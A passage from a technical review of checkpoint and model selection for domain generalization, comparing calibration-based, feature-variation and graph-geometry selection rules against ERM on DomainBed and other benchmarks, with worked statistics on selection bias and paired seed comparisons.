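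4. Rescale each measure so that the best remaining checkpoint gets 0 and the worst gets 1. Score each checkpoint by the larger of its two values, and choose the lowest score. Ties go to the checkpoint with higher source accuracy.

In an invented example, the rule passes over both the most accurate checkpoint and the one with the best probabilities.

| Checkpoint | Source accuracy | NLL | Class-wise error | Rescaled NLL, class-wise error | Score |
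|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85.0% | 0.60 | 3.0 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 84.8% | 0.52 | 2.4 | 0.20, 0.00 | 0.20 |
| C | 84.6% | 0.50 | 2.8 | 0.00, 0.67 | 0.67 |
| D | 84.2% | 0.45 | 2.0 | excluded | – |

The rule selects B. D has the lowest values on both reliability measures but trails A by 0.8 points in accuracy.

The accuracy limit keeps the rule from selecting a very weak model, but it also excludes the kind of robust model that calibration could have identified. On Coloured MNIST, the shape-only model is 10 points less accurate than the colour-only one, far outside the tolerance. The rule can help only when a more robust checkpoint nearly matches the best source accuracy.

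### What the reselection gained

Liu and colleagues tested the rule on 540 DomainBed runs with 51 checkpoints each, trained with ERM, CORAL, group DRO, IRM and VREx, which applies the REx penalty to domains. They used only source data from the 180 PACS runs to choose the two reliability measures and the tolerance, then applied the rule to the 360 runs on Office-Home and Terra Incognita. The table compares the rule's target-domain results with those from choosing the checkpoint with the highest source accuracy.

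| Measure | Office-Home: highest accuracy | Office-Home: reliability rule | Terra Incognita: highest accuracy | Terra Incognita: reliability rule | Mean change, 360 runs (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, % | 60.87 | 61.06 | 42.74 | 42.97 | +0.21 (−0.06 to +0.50) |
| ECE | 2.77 | 2.48 | 9.10 | 8.90 | −0.24 (−0.40 to −0.09) |
| Class-wise error | 3.32 | 3.05 | 11.35 | 11.25 | −0.18 (−0.28 to −0.08) |
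| NLL | 4.27 | 4.24 | 2.34 | 2.32 | −0.030 (−0.048 to −0.012) |

The probabilities improved slightly, but the accuracy gain could be zero. The intervals may also be too narrow, because they treat runs that share random seeds as independent. Liu and colleagues had not committed to using the larger rescaled value before seeing these datasets, but two other ways of combining the measures gave nearly the same results.

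The calibration errors in this table are the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, multiplied by 100, so they look smaller than ordinary ECE values. Dividing by 100 and taking the square root gives a typical gap on Office-Home of 16.6 points with the highest-accuracy checkpoint and 15.7 with the reliability rule. On Terra Incognita, the corresponding gaps are 30.2 and 29.8 points. These gaps are large enough that users would have little reason to trust either model's stated confidence.

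The average change in accuracy is small, but the changes in individual runs are larger. The rule chose a different checkpoint from the usual one in 264 of the 540 runs. Target accuracy fell in 118 of these 264 runs (45%), and by at least one point in 76. For ERM alone, the mean change was +0.35 points on Office-Home, +0.53 on Terra Incognita and −0.69 on PACS.

Source accuracy barely predicts target accuracy among the checkpoints that pass the 0.5-point limit. In runs with at least three such checkpoints, Liu and colleagues found average rank correlations between the two of −0.05 on Office-Home, 0.14 on PACS and 0.07 on Terra Incognita. Giving up half a point of source accuracy therefore sacrifices little target accuracy on average. The combined reliability score carried over better on Office-Home, where its source and target values had a correlation of 0.51, but the correlation was only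 0.09 on PACS and 0.11 on Terra Incognita.

If source accuracy barely predicts target accuracy in this range, any change of checkpoint might produce the gain in target accuracy. Liu and colleagues report results for a random choice among the eligible checkpoints only on PACS, where it reached 80.4%, compared with 80.6% for the reliability rule and 80.7% for the highest source accuracy. Without the same control on the other two datasets, we can't attribute the 0.21-point gain to reliability.

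Developers who mainly want better probabilities can use temperature scaling, a simpler method that divides a model's raw class scores by one number fitted on source data. This changes the confidence of each prediction but not the predicted label. In a separate comparison on Office-Home and Terra Incognita, Liu and colleagues found that temperature scaling lowered the ECE of the highest-accuracy checkpoint from 5.58 to 5.00. The checkpoint chosen by the reliability rule had an ECE of 5.48 without temperature scaling. When both checkpoints were scaled, their ECE was almost the same, and the reliability rule's checkpoint was slightly worse on the other two measures.

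Other ways of using the source data improved accuracy or calibration more than the reliability rule did. In a rerun on Office-Home, averaging checkpoint weights reached 62.6% accuracy, against 61.0% for the reliability rule, with lower calibration errors. Choosing the checkpoint by leave-one-domain-out accuracy instead of the reliability rule made no clear difference to target accuracy for ERM and VREx, but it lowered ordinary ECE by 2.8 points. The reliability rule takes less compute because it needs only the validation predictions of checkpoints already saved.

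### Why calibration alone chose untrained checkpoints

Liu and colleagues also tried each reliability measure without the accuracy limit.

| Choice of checkpoint | Office-Home runs choosing step 0 | Office-Home accuracy | PACS accuracy | Terra Incognita accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest source accuracy | – | 60.9% | 80.7% | 42.7% |
| Lowest ECE | 94.4% | 2.6% | 73.6% | 41.4% |
| Lowest class-wise error | 95.6% | 1.9% | 52.2% | 28.2% |
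| Lowest NLL | – | 60.4% | 80.0% | 42.8% |

At step 0, the network has pretrained features but an untrained last layer. Office-Home has 65 classes, so the network gives each class a probability close to 1/65, or 1.5%, and its top prediction is right only slightly more often than that. Confidence and accuracy are both close to zero, so the gap between them is tiny. In a trained network with 76% source accuracy, confidence can differ from accuracy by much more.

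PACS has only seven classes, so an untrained network's confidence and accuracy are both closer to 14%, and the gap between them can be larger. This may be why selecting by ECE led to step 0 in only 7.8% of the PACS runs.

NLL avoids the collapse because it penalizes uninformative probabilities. A network that gives every Office-Home class a probability of 1/65 has an NLL of $\ln 65 = 4.17$ per image, even if its confidence matches its accuracy. The NLL is only 0.69 for one that gives the correct class a probability of 50%.

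By the same calculation, the highest-accuracy checkpoints on Office-Home in the main results had a worse mean target NLL (4.27) than uniform guessing, despite 61% accuracy. A few very confident wrong predictions can raise the mean this much because NLL has no upper limit. On Office-Home, the NLL of eligible IRM checkpoints varied within a run by 11.4 on average, compared with less than 0.2 for each other method. The mean NLL on Office-Home largely reflects IRM's failures, so it is a poor summary of a typical run.

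### How much the accuracy limit guarantees

The 0.5-point limit applies to accuracy measured on a finite validation set. Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on the true source accuracy, meaning the average over the source domains with unlimited data. Suppose a run has $T$ checkpoints and $E$ source domains, with $n_e$ validation images from domain $e$. Define

$$r = 100\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2T/\alpha)}{2E^2}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\frac{1}{n_e}} .$$

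With probability at least $1-\alpha$, every checkpoint's measured accuracy is within $r$ points of its true accuracy. Any checkpoint that meets the limit then has a true accuracy at most $0.5 + 2r$ points below the best. The bound includes $2r$ because the chosen checkpoint's measured accuracy may be up to $r$ points too high and the best checkpoint's up to $r$ points too low.

For 51 checkpoints, three domains, 1,000 images from each and 95% confidence,

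$$r = 100\sqrt{\frac{\ln 2040}{18}\times 0.003} \approx 3.56 .$$

The margin $2r$ is about 7.1 points, so the bound allows the chosen checkpoint to be as much as 7.6 points worse than the best one, even on the source domains. Reducing the margin to 0.5 points would require about 203,000 validation images per domain.

The bound is pessimistic because it holds for any set of checkpoints and any pattern of errors. A more realistic estimate accounts for neighbouring checkpoints being right and wrong on mostly the same images. If exactly one of two checkpoints is right on 6% of the 3,000 images, the standard error of the difference in their accuracies is at most 0.45 points. A tolerance of 0.5 points therefore treats checkpoints as equal when the validation set is barely large enough to distinguish them, so it is sensible to choose between them with a second measure.

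The proof requires that the validation images did not influence training, and it covers source accuracy only.

### Stability of features between source domains

Calibration checks a model's final output in each domain. *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2021) instead examines the features used to compute that output. Here, a feature $\phi$ is a single number the network computes from an image. A useful feature should have a similar distribution across domains for images of the same class, and different distributions for different classes.

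Let $\rho$ be a distance between two distributions, and let $P(\phi^e \mid y)$ be the distribution of the feature in domain $e$ for images with label $y$. The variation of the feature over a set of domains $\mathcal{E}$ is the largest distance between any two domains for the same class:

$$V(\phi,\mathcal{E}) = \max_y \sup_{e,e'\in\mathcal{E}} \rho\big(P(\phi^e\mid y),\,P(\phi^{e'}\mid y)\big) .$$

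Its informativeness is the distance between two classes in the domain where they are closest, averaged over all pairs of the $K$ classes:

$$I(\phi,\mathcal{E}) = \frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{y\neq y'} \min_{e\in\mathcal{E}} \rho\big(P(\phi^e\mid y),\,P(\phi^e\mid y')\big) .$$

The values below are for DomainBed's Coloured MNIST with the reversed domain as the target, calculated using total variation distance. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The shape feature is an ideal one that matches the label 75% of the time.

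| Feature | Variation, source domains | Informativeness, source domains | Variation, all three domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Shape | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Colour is the more informative feature but the less stable. Its variation is 0.1 between the source domains and 0.8 once the target is included.

Ye and colleagues describe this growth with an expansion function $s$. It is increasing, is never smaller than its input, and approaches zero as the input does. They call a problem learnable if there is an expansion function and a threshold $\delta$ such that every feature with informativeness of at least $\delta$ satisfies

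$$V(\phi,\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}) \le s\big(V(\phi,\mathcal{E}_{\text{source}})\big) .$$

An informative feature that is almost stable across the source domains must then be almost stable across all domains. For Coloured MNIST, Ye and colleagues prove that $s$ is a straight line whose slope is the range of colour agreement over all domains divided by its range over the source domains. Here the slope is 0.8/0.1 = 8. If the 90% and 10% domains were the sources and the 80% domain the target, the slope would be 1, because colour agreement would vary as much across the sources as across all domains.

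Ye and colleagues also give an example of a problem that isn't learnable. In every source domain, one class has a red background and the other a blue one, and the colours are swapped in the target. Within each class, background colour has no variation across the source domains, and its informativeness is as high as possible. A selection rule that rewards low variation and high informativeness would therefore choose the wrong feature, and selecting for calibration has the same limitation.

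They prove that a function of $s(V)$ bounds the increase in worst-domain loss from the source domains to all domains. For a network with a linear last layer and a suitable loss, the increase is at most a constant times $s(V)$, where $V$ is now the largest variation of any normalised linear combination of the features. They also construct problems in which the increase is at least a constant times $s(V)$, so the dependence on variation can't be removed in general. A developer can't calculate the bound because $s$ depends on the unseen domains.

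Ye and colleagues ran a check on Office-Home with about two million features from thousands of trained models. Some uninformative features were almost constant across the source domains but varied widely elsewhere, and no expansion function fits those features. An expansion function did fit once the researchers kept only features with informativeness of at least 0.15. They used the target domains to find it, so the result is evidence about Office-Home rather than a test to run before deployment.

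### Selecting by accuracy minus variation

For selection, Ye and colleagues give each model $f$ the score

$$\text{Acc}_f - r_0 V_f , \qquad r_0 = \frac{\text{standard deviation of accuracy}}{\text{standard deviation of variation}} .$$

$\text{Acc}_f$ is validation accuracy on the source domains, and $V_f$ is the average variation of the model's 2,048 features. The standard deviations of both are computed over the models within ten points of the best validation accuracy. An increase of one standard deviation in accuracy counts as much as a decrease of one standard deviation in variation.

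| Invented candidate | Validation accuracy | Variation | Score with $r_0 \approx 23.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 85% | 0.30 | 77.9 |
| Q | 84% | 0.20 | 79.2 |
| R | 82% | 0.18 | 77.7 |

The rule selects Q, which is one point less accurate than P but much more stable. R is slightly more stable than Q, but not by enough to make up for its lower accuracy.

The weight $r_0$ depends on which other models the developer trained. With only two candidates, one more accurate and the other more stable, the two terms cancel and the scores are always equal. The colour-only and shape-only models on Coloured MNIST would tie in this way if they were the only candidates, so which of them scored higher would depend on the other models in the pool.

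The score also departs from the theory by averaging the variation of individual features across domains. Two features can each be stable while their combination is not. Suppose that, for a given class, both features have the same bell-shaped distribution in every domain, but they are always equal in one domain and always opposite in another. Their sum is spread widely in the first domain and is always zero in the second, yet the average variation across domains is zero. Ye and colleagues say that the average was enough to improve selection in practice.

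They trained 200 models for each target domain, using ERM, CORAL, group DRO, IRM and Mixup with various settings, then used each rule to choose one. The last column shows ERM's accuracy in DomainBed with training-domain validation.

| Dataset | Chosen by validation accuracy | Chosen by accuracy minus variation | ERM in DomainBed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.9% | 86.6% | 85.7% |
| Office-Home | 67.1% | 68.1% | 67.5% |
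| VLCS | 75.7% | 76.3% | 77.4% |

The new score raised target accuracy by 1.1 points on average. It did better on nine of the twelve targets, chose the same model on two and did slightly worse on one. More than half of the total gain came from the art domains of PACS and Office-Home, where accuracy rose by 3.5 and 3.9 points.

Ye and colleagues call the advantage significant but give no error bars, and each figure depends on a single chosen model per target. They also don't report ERM separately. The chosen models were 0.9 points better than DomainBed's ERM on PACS, 0.6 better on Office-Home and 1.1 worse on VLCS. This comparison is rough because the training settings differ, but it gives little reason to think that choosing by the score gives a clearly better model than ERM on these datasets.

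The case for variation is stronger on Coloured MNIST, where validation accuracy was negatively correlated with accuracy on the unseen domains. Models with lower variation still tended to be more accurate on those domains.

### The geometry of each class

Measuring variation requires at least two source domains. *TopoGeoScore* (Hazratian, Zia and Nguyen, 2026) proposes a score that can work with one. For each checkpoint, it builds a separate graph for every class from the network's final features for the labelled source images. Two images are linked if each is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours, and links between closer images get more weight.

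They summarise each graph in three ways and combine the results over all classes.

The first summary measures the overall complexity of the links. It is the sum of the logarithms of the positive eigenvalues of the graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that records which images are linked. On a connected graph, this sum depends on the number of spanning trees, which are the smallest sets of links that still connect every image. Three images linked in a triangle score 0.81, and three linked in a chain score 0.69. Hazratian and colleagues treat lower values as better, so the chain would rank above the triangle on this summary alone, although a triangle looks more like a tight cluster.

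The second summary, Ollivier–Ricci curvature, compares the surroundings of two linked images $u$ and $v$:

$$\kappa(u,v) = 1 - \frac{W_1(\mu_u,\mu_v)}{d(u,v)} .$$

Here $d(u,v)$ is the distance between the images, and $\mu_u$ is the distribution of endpoints of a short random walk from $u$. $W_1$ is the average distance needed to move one of these distributions onto the other. Curvature is positive when the images' surroundings are closer together than the images are, as in a dense cluster, and negative when the link joins separate clusters. Higher average curvature counts as better.

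The third summary uses topology to measure defects such as loops and disconnected pieces. A fourth term measures how much the first two summaries disagree, and a fifth multiplies that disagreement by the third summary. The score is a weighted sum of all five terms, and the method selects the checkpoint with the lowest score.

Hazratian and colleagues learn the five weights without target data. They alter the features in ways that should preserve their structure, such as rotating them or adding slight noise, and penalise any change in the score. They also damage the structure, for example by shuffling the labels, and apply a penalty unless the score rises by a set margin. This makes the score sensitive to badly damaged class structure, but it does not establish whether the same weights can rank two properly trained checkpoints, because the training does not use accuracy under shift.

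The weights are restricted to non-negative values to prevent greater complexity, more defects or more disagreement from improving a checkpoint's score. But the five terms aren't independent. Raising complexity can reduce the disagreement between complexity and curvature, and if the disagreement term has a larger weight than the complexity term, the score improves. The restriction makes each weight easier to interpret but doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour.

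Hazratian and colleagues report that the score tracks robustness and allows near-oracle selection in their main experiments. These cover corrupted and otherwise shifted CIFAR images, corrupted ImageNet images with different network architectures, a citation network that changes over time, and transfer between the language datasets MNLI and HANS.

Near-oracle selection on corrupted images is less impressive if source accuracy does nearly as well. The linear trend that Miller and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 with artificial fog implies that in-distribution accuracy ranks about 97% of random pairs of models correctly. The transfer from MNLI to HANS is a harder test of spurious correlation, because word overlap, a useful cue in MNLI, leads to the wrong answer for many sentence pairs in HANS.

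### Robustness or training time

Testing any such score on checkpoints from one training run can also be misleading. If a developer saves 21 checkpoints and both the geometric score and target accuracy improve steadily during training, the two will be strongly correlated even if the score measures only how long the network has trained.

A partial correlation can help to separate the two. Let $r_{sa}$ be the correlation between the score and target accuracy, and $r_{st}$ and $r_{at}$ their correlations with the training step, with the signs set so that better scores are higher. The correlation that remains after allowing for a straight-line effect of the training step is

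$$\frac{r_{sa}-r_{st}\,r_{at}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{st}^2)(1-r_{at}^2)}} .$$

If the score and target accuracy have a correlation of 0.90, and each has a correlation of 0.95 with the training step, their partial correlation controlling for training step is −0.03. The developer could then do as well by choosing the last checkpoint, despite the score's high correlation with accuracy.

Twenty-one checkpoints are also too few to detect a moderate effect. Even if they were independent, a partial correlation would have to exceed about 0.44 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training, so the real threshold is higher. One run therefore can't show that a score measures robustness. Several runs of equal length would give better evidence, as would comparing only checkpoints with nearly equal source accuracy, as Liu and colleagues did. Their results suggest that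 this comparison is a hard test to pass, since the reliability score's rank correlation was close to 0.1 on two of the three datasets.

### Measures tested on 12,000 ERM models

In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) avoided this problem by comparing separate training runs. They trained about 12,000 ERM models on Rotated MNIST, PACS and VLCS, with 100 random hyperparameter settings for each choice of training domains. They kept only the last checkpoint of each run, at step 5,000, so differences in target accuracy can't come from the number of training steps. Source accuracy predicted target accuracy reasonably well, but models with the same source accuracy still differed considerably on the target.

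They first tested the theory of Ben-David and colleagues, which DomainBed cites in support of training-domain validation. For a classifier $c$, it gives the bound

$$\varepsilon_T(c) \le \varepsilon_S(c) + d(S,T) + \lambda ,$$

where $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ are the source and target error rates. The divergence $d$ is large when a second classifier can easily tell source features from target features. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error that one classifier could achieve on both domains.

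The theory had limited power to predict which models would do well on the target. Its assumption that $\lambda$ is small mostly held, but the bound was loose, and models could generalise well even when their source and target features were easy to tell apart. For example, a network might encode the object in one feature and the picture's style in another. The style feature separates photographs from sketches perfectly and makes the divergence large, but it doesn't reduce accuracy if the last layer gives it no weight.

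Vedantam and colleagues then compared a range of measures that have less theory behind them. The best predictors included:

- predictive entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many classes;
- measures based on Fisher information, which reflects how strongly the predictions respond to small changes in the weights;
- maximum mean discrepancy, here a distance between source and target features;
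- the norm of the Jacobian, which shows how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input;
- a Mixup criterion, which is based on the model's behaviour on blended inputs.

Maximum mean discrepancy compares source features with target features, as the divergence in the theory does, but it predicted target accuracy better. The choice of distance evidently matters. This is a reason for caution about Ye and colleagues' variation, which also depends on a distance between feature distributions.

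These results don't provide a rule for selecting models from source data alone, because Vedantam and colleagues allowed the measures to use unlabelled target images. They set aside half of each target domain for the measures and used the other half to measure accuracy. Calculating the maximum mean discrepancy between source and target requires target images. A developer could instead measure the distance between two source domains, as Ye and colleagues do, but would then have to assume that features stable across the source domains stay stable on the target.

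## Measuring the gain over the ERM model

Ahmed and colleagues could show that models tuned on in-distribution data beat ERM because they had built a systematically shifted test set to measure the gain. A developer who follows the same procedure without such a test set may get the same improvement but can't verify it. The selection rule's success on published benchmarks doesn't give the developer a way to check that the selected model is more robust.

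### What source data can show

A developer can use source data to check that the chosen model has lost little accuracy in distribution. Suppose the developer sets aside 4,000 labelled source images that play no part in training or selection, and decides beforehand to accept a loss of up to one percentage point. The ERM model correctly classifies 60 images that the robust model gets wrong, and the robust model correctly classifies 50 that the ERM model gets wrong. The robust model is then 0.25 points less accurate, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 0.3, so any loss is probably within the limit. Because both models are tested on the same images, the standard error is only 0.26 points, compared with 0.67 if each model had 90% accuracy on a separate set of 4,000.

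A developer can also use source data to measure a gain in accuracy on minority examples, if they can identify those examples and have enough of them. Most of the datasets in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* had 200 validation images, with only two in each minority group. One more correct answer in such a group therefore raises its accuracy by 50 percentage points and the average over four groups by 12.5.

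In one version of Camelyon17, 98% of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98% of the tumours from another. The ERM model scored 99.0% on the validation set, which had only two images from each minority group. Its only errors were the two images from one of these groups. On a test set with equal groups, its accuracy was 55.3%. If it was nearly perfect on the majority groups, it got only about 11% of the minority images right, compared with 50% in the validation set.

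A developer can also look at how a model responds to edited images. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), one of the correction methods in the reproducibility study, uses a generative model to edit each image until the classifier's prediction changes. An expert then judges whether the edited image shows the other class. If the classifier relies on a hospital's staining colour, many edits will change the colour but not the tissue, and the expert will reject them. Feedback accuracy is the share of edits the expert accepts, and measuring it requires no group labels or shifted data.

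The study used feedback accuracy to decide how long to fine-tune with CFKD, and CFKD then had the highest group-balanced test accuracy in six of nine cases. However, on another version of Camelyon17, CFKD left group-balanced accuracy unchanged at 75.4% and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. The "expert" was also a model trained on balanced data, which a developer in this position wouldn't have. Feedback accuracy can expose reliance on a feature that nobody has labelled, but it doesn't measure accuracy under shift.

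None of these checks covers combinations that the source data lack, such as a red 4 in the coloured digits.

### Three different gains from choosing a checkpoint

A gain from selection is hard to establish even without a systematic shift. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) studied which checkpoint to keep after fine-tuning a language model on example answers, a form of ERM.

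Their main analysis covers 60 training runs in 19 configurations, each a combination of model, task and training setup. The models come from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families and have between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. The test questions come from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH-500. Each run saved 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints, and three selectors chose among them:

- Generated accuracy is the share of validation questions that the checkpoint answers correctly.
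- Checkpoint agreement is the share of validation questions on which the checkpoint gives the most common answer among all the run's checkpoints. It requires no correct answers.
- NLL selection takes the checkpoint with the lowest negative log-likelihood on the correct validation answers.

Chang and colleagues gave each selector between 32 and about 310 validation examples, while keeping the checkpoints and test questions fixed. Let $G_r(n)$ be the test accuracy of the checkpoint that rule $r$ chooses with $n$ examples, minus the test accuracy of the run's final checkpoint. They then define

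$$H_r(n) = G_r(n) - G_{\text{NLL}}(n), \qquad D_r = G_r(\text{full}) - G_r(32).$$

The comparison was repeated on 12 new runs with commonsense questions, using up to 1,024 validation questions and 4,000 test questions. The table gives the gains in percentage points with 95% intervals. $G$ is the gain over keeping the final checkpoint and $H$ is the gain over selecting by NLL, both with the full validation set. $D$ is the gain from having more validation data.

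| Task | Selector | More data ($D$) | Over NLL ($H$) | Over final checkpoint ($G$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Generated accuracy | 0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) | 0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | 0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) |
| Mathematics | Agreement | 0.29 (0.11 to 0.50) | 0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) | 0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) |
| Mathematics | NLL | 0.05 (−0.05 to 0.14) | – | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) |
| Commonsense | Generated accuracy | 0.87 (0.55 to 1.32) | 1.05 (0.47 to 1.39) | 0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) |
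| Commonsense | Agreement | 0.27 (0.17 to 0.37) | 1.08 (0.50 to 1.50) | 0.12 (−0.03 to 0.28) |
| Commonsense | NLL | 0.42 (−0.22 to 1.13) | – | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) |

Selecting by generated accuracy clearly beats selecting by NLL, but in mathematics almost all of the 0.71-point difference arises because selecting by NLL is 0.70 points worse than keeping the final checkpoint. A developer could have had about the same accuracy without any validation data by keeping the final checkpoint. The benefit of more validation data was similarly limited to roughly matching that checkpoint. With 32 mathematics examples, selecting by generated accuracy was on average 0.31 points worse than keeping the final checkpoint, and using the full set roughly removed that deficit.

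Chang and colleagues treat an interval that includes zero as inconclusive, not as proof that two choices are equally good. The intervals still put a plausible upper limit on the average gain, about a third of a point for generated accuracy in mathematics. The gain over the final checkpoint varied a good deal between configurations and was positive in 9 of the 19 and negative in 10. In a further test on GSM8K with 1,024 distinct validation questions, the estimated gain was 0.35 points. That test had only four configurations, and its interval ran from −0.36 to 1.34, so a useful gain there is possible but not established.

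Research on robustness can run into the same problem when the reference is the ERM model instead of the final checkpoint. On VLCS, for example, Ye and colleagues' score beat validation accuracy but not DomainBed's ERM. Beating a weak selector is a reason to prefer the new selector, but not a reason to prefer the model it chooses to ERM.

### How reusing the selection examples inflates the gain

Luck usually inflates the highest checkpoint score, and the effect can be large. Suppose eleven checkpoints are equally good, and the noise in their scores is independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The highest score will then average about 1.3 points above the final checkpoint's score, although choosing that checkpoint gains nothing.

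Chang and colleagues measured this inflation on 75 runs. For each of 200 random splits per run, they divided the test questions in half, chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the final checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 points on the questions used to choose it but by only 0.05 points on the others (95% interval −0.22 to 0.34).

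Selecting by agreement uses no correct answers, but it still produced an inflation of 0.31 points, though this was smaller. The most common answer is probably right more often than not, so a checkpoint that happens to agree with the others on a set of questions will tend to do well on them. Selecting and testing on the same examples is therefore unsafe even when the labels are hidden.

Oracle selection has this bias too when researchers report accuracy on the same examples they used for selection. On the full test sets, the best checkpoint in each run was on average 0.97 points better than the final one. The split-half result suggests that much of this lead was luck.

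### When no candidate is robust

No selection rule can find a model that is absent from the candidates. Let $S(f)$ be a model's accuracy under shift, $f_0$ the ERM reference model, $\hat f$ the chosen candidate and $f^*$ the candidate with the highest accuracy under shift. Then

$$S(\hat f) - S(f_0) = \big[S(f^*) - S(f_0)\big] - \big[S(f^*) - S(\hat f)\big].$$

The first bracket is the gain available from the candidates, and the second is the part of that gain that selection fails to capture. A perfect selection rule would make the second bracket zero, but it can't raise the first, which requires different training.

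*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the available gain was small. It studies provenance shift, a change in how often each data source goes with each label. In the training data, about 20% of the texts from one source and 80% of those from the other have the positive label. The shifted test reverses these proportions.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, as a classifier on three datasets. The task in SHAC is to detect drug abuse in clinical notes from two institutions. In MIMIC-Location, it is to predict death in hospital from the notes of patients admitted by two routes, and in HateSpeech, it is to detect hate speech in texts from two collections. The ERM models did well in distribution from early in training, but their accuracy under shift rose slowly or even fell, and it never came close to their in-distribution accuracy. Tan and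 colleagues conclude that even oracle selection among the ERM checkpoints would not have produced a satisfactory model.

That conclusion applies only to the checkpoints from one chosen hyperparameter setting per dataset, so another setting might have done better. The size of the failure also varied. The next table shows each model's percentage accuracy under shift on the source where it did worse, with standard deviations over five seeds.

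| Training method | SHAC | MIMIC-Location | HateSpeech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83 ± 3 | 37 ± 6 | 51 ± 5 | 57 |
| Downsampling | 87 ± 2 | 47 ± 5 | 61 ± 5 | 65 |
| Upsampling | 87 ± 2 | 47 ± 4 | 58 ± 4 | 64 |
| IRM | 85 ± 2 | 40 ± 5 | 51 ± 3 | 59 |
| Group DRO | 84 ± 3 | 36 ± 9 | 50 ± 5 | 57 |

Downsampling discards training texts until source and label are unrelated, which leaves about 40% of the data here. Training then uses the ordinary ERM loss. Tan and colleagues applied the same selection rule to all candidate models, so the improvement came from producing different candidates.

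The measure in the table is called worst-group accuracy, but its groups appear to be the two sources, not the four combinations of source and label. Accuracy within a combination wouldn't change if only the proportions of the combinations changed, but this measure changes a lot. Selecting by in-distribution accuracy on the worse source can still reward a model for guessing the label from the source.

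A developer who knows where each text came from could detect this problem in advance, because the training sources contain all four combinations of source and label. Suppose a model correctly classifies 95% of the texts with a source's common label, but only 40% of those with its rare label. Its accuracy on that source is 84% when the common label makes up 80% of the texts, and 51% when that label makes up 20%. Tan and colleagues recommend this kind of stress test before deployment. Under systematic shift, the developer doesn't have these accuracies to reweight.

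### A fair comparison with ERM

Researchers who do have shifted test data can use the following procedure to find out whether a robust method and its selection rule improve on ERM.

1. Give ERM and the robust method the same number of hyperparameter settings and checkpoints, with the same pretrained weights and data augmentation.
2. Use the same selection rule for both methods, and also report the accuracy of ERM's final checkpoint.
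3. Record every choice before calculating any test accuracy.
4. Test on shifted data that played no part in training or selection. Keep near-duplicates, such as reworded versions of one question, on the same side of the split.
5. Repeat the comparison with several random seeds. For each seed, use the same data for both methods and subtract ERM's accuracy from the robust method's.
6. Report the average difference with an interval, both under shift and in distribution.

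Tan and colleagues follow much of this procedure. They tried 16 random hyperparameter settings for each method, chose among them by the same rule, and for each seed trained all methods on the same subset of the data. But 16 settings cover the two hyperparameters they searched for ERM more thoroughly than the ten or more for DANN. DANN's search ended with the default values on all three datasets, so 16 settings may have been too few to improve on them. Trying the same number of settings for each method shows which one a developer with limited computing power should use, but it may not show each method's best performance.

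Tan and colleagues chose the hyperparameters once and then retrained with five seeds, so their standard deviations, unlike DomainBed's error bars, also don't include the variation from the hyperparameter search.

Runs that share a model and a dataset tend to give similar results, so treating them as independent can make an interval too narrow. Chang and colleagues avoid this by bootstrapping whole configurations. They draw 19 configurations at random from the original 19, allowing repeats, and keep all the seeds of each one together. They calculate the average gain for each of 20,000 such draws and take the middle 95% of these averages as the interval.

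### A paired comparison that stays inconclusive

In this invented example, a researcher trains ERM and a robust method with five seeds and tests the selected models on the same shifted data.

| Seed | ERM | Robust method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.0% | 64.5% | +3.5 |
| 2 | 58.2% | 57.6% | −0.6 |
| 3 | 63.4% | 66.1% | +2.7 |
| 4 | 55.9% | 60.3% | +4.4 |
| 5 | 60.5% | 59.5% | −1.0 |
| Mean | 59.8% | 61.6% | +1.8 |

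The differences have a standard deviation of 2.45 points. With five pairs, the 95% interval uses the value 2.776 from Student's $t$ distribution:

$$1.8 \pm 2.776 \times \frac{2.45}{\sqrt5} = 1.8 \pm 3.0 .$$

The interval runs from −1.2 to +4.8 points. The robust method is ahead on average and in three of the five pairs, but the data are compatible with both a small loss and a gain of more than four points. They therefore don't establish that it is better or that the two methods are equally good. The accuracy gain from Liu and colleagues' reliability rule is also inconclusive, but its interval, from −0.06 to +0.50, rules out a large gain.

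Pairing the runs narrowed the interval because some seeds were harder than others for both methods. Treating the two columns as unrelated samples would have given 1.8 ± 4.7. With ten seeds and the same mean and standard deviation, the lower end of the paired interval would be just above zero. The researcher has to fix the number of seeds in advance, though, because adding seeds until the interval excludes zero is another way of selecting a lucky result.

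More seeds reduce only the uncertainty from training. The interval doesn't reflect how much the result would vary with other test images from the same target, which the researcher could estimate by resampling the images. It also doesn't reflect variation across targets. If all the test images come from one hospital, the researcher can't tell whether the robust method would beat ERM at another, even with a hundred seeds.
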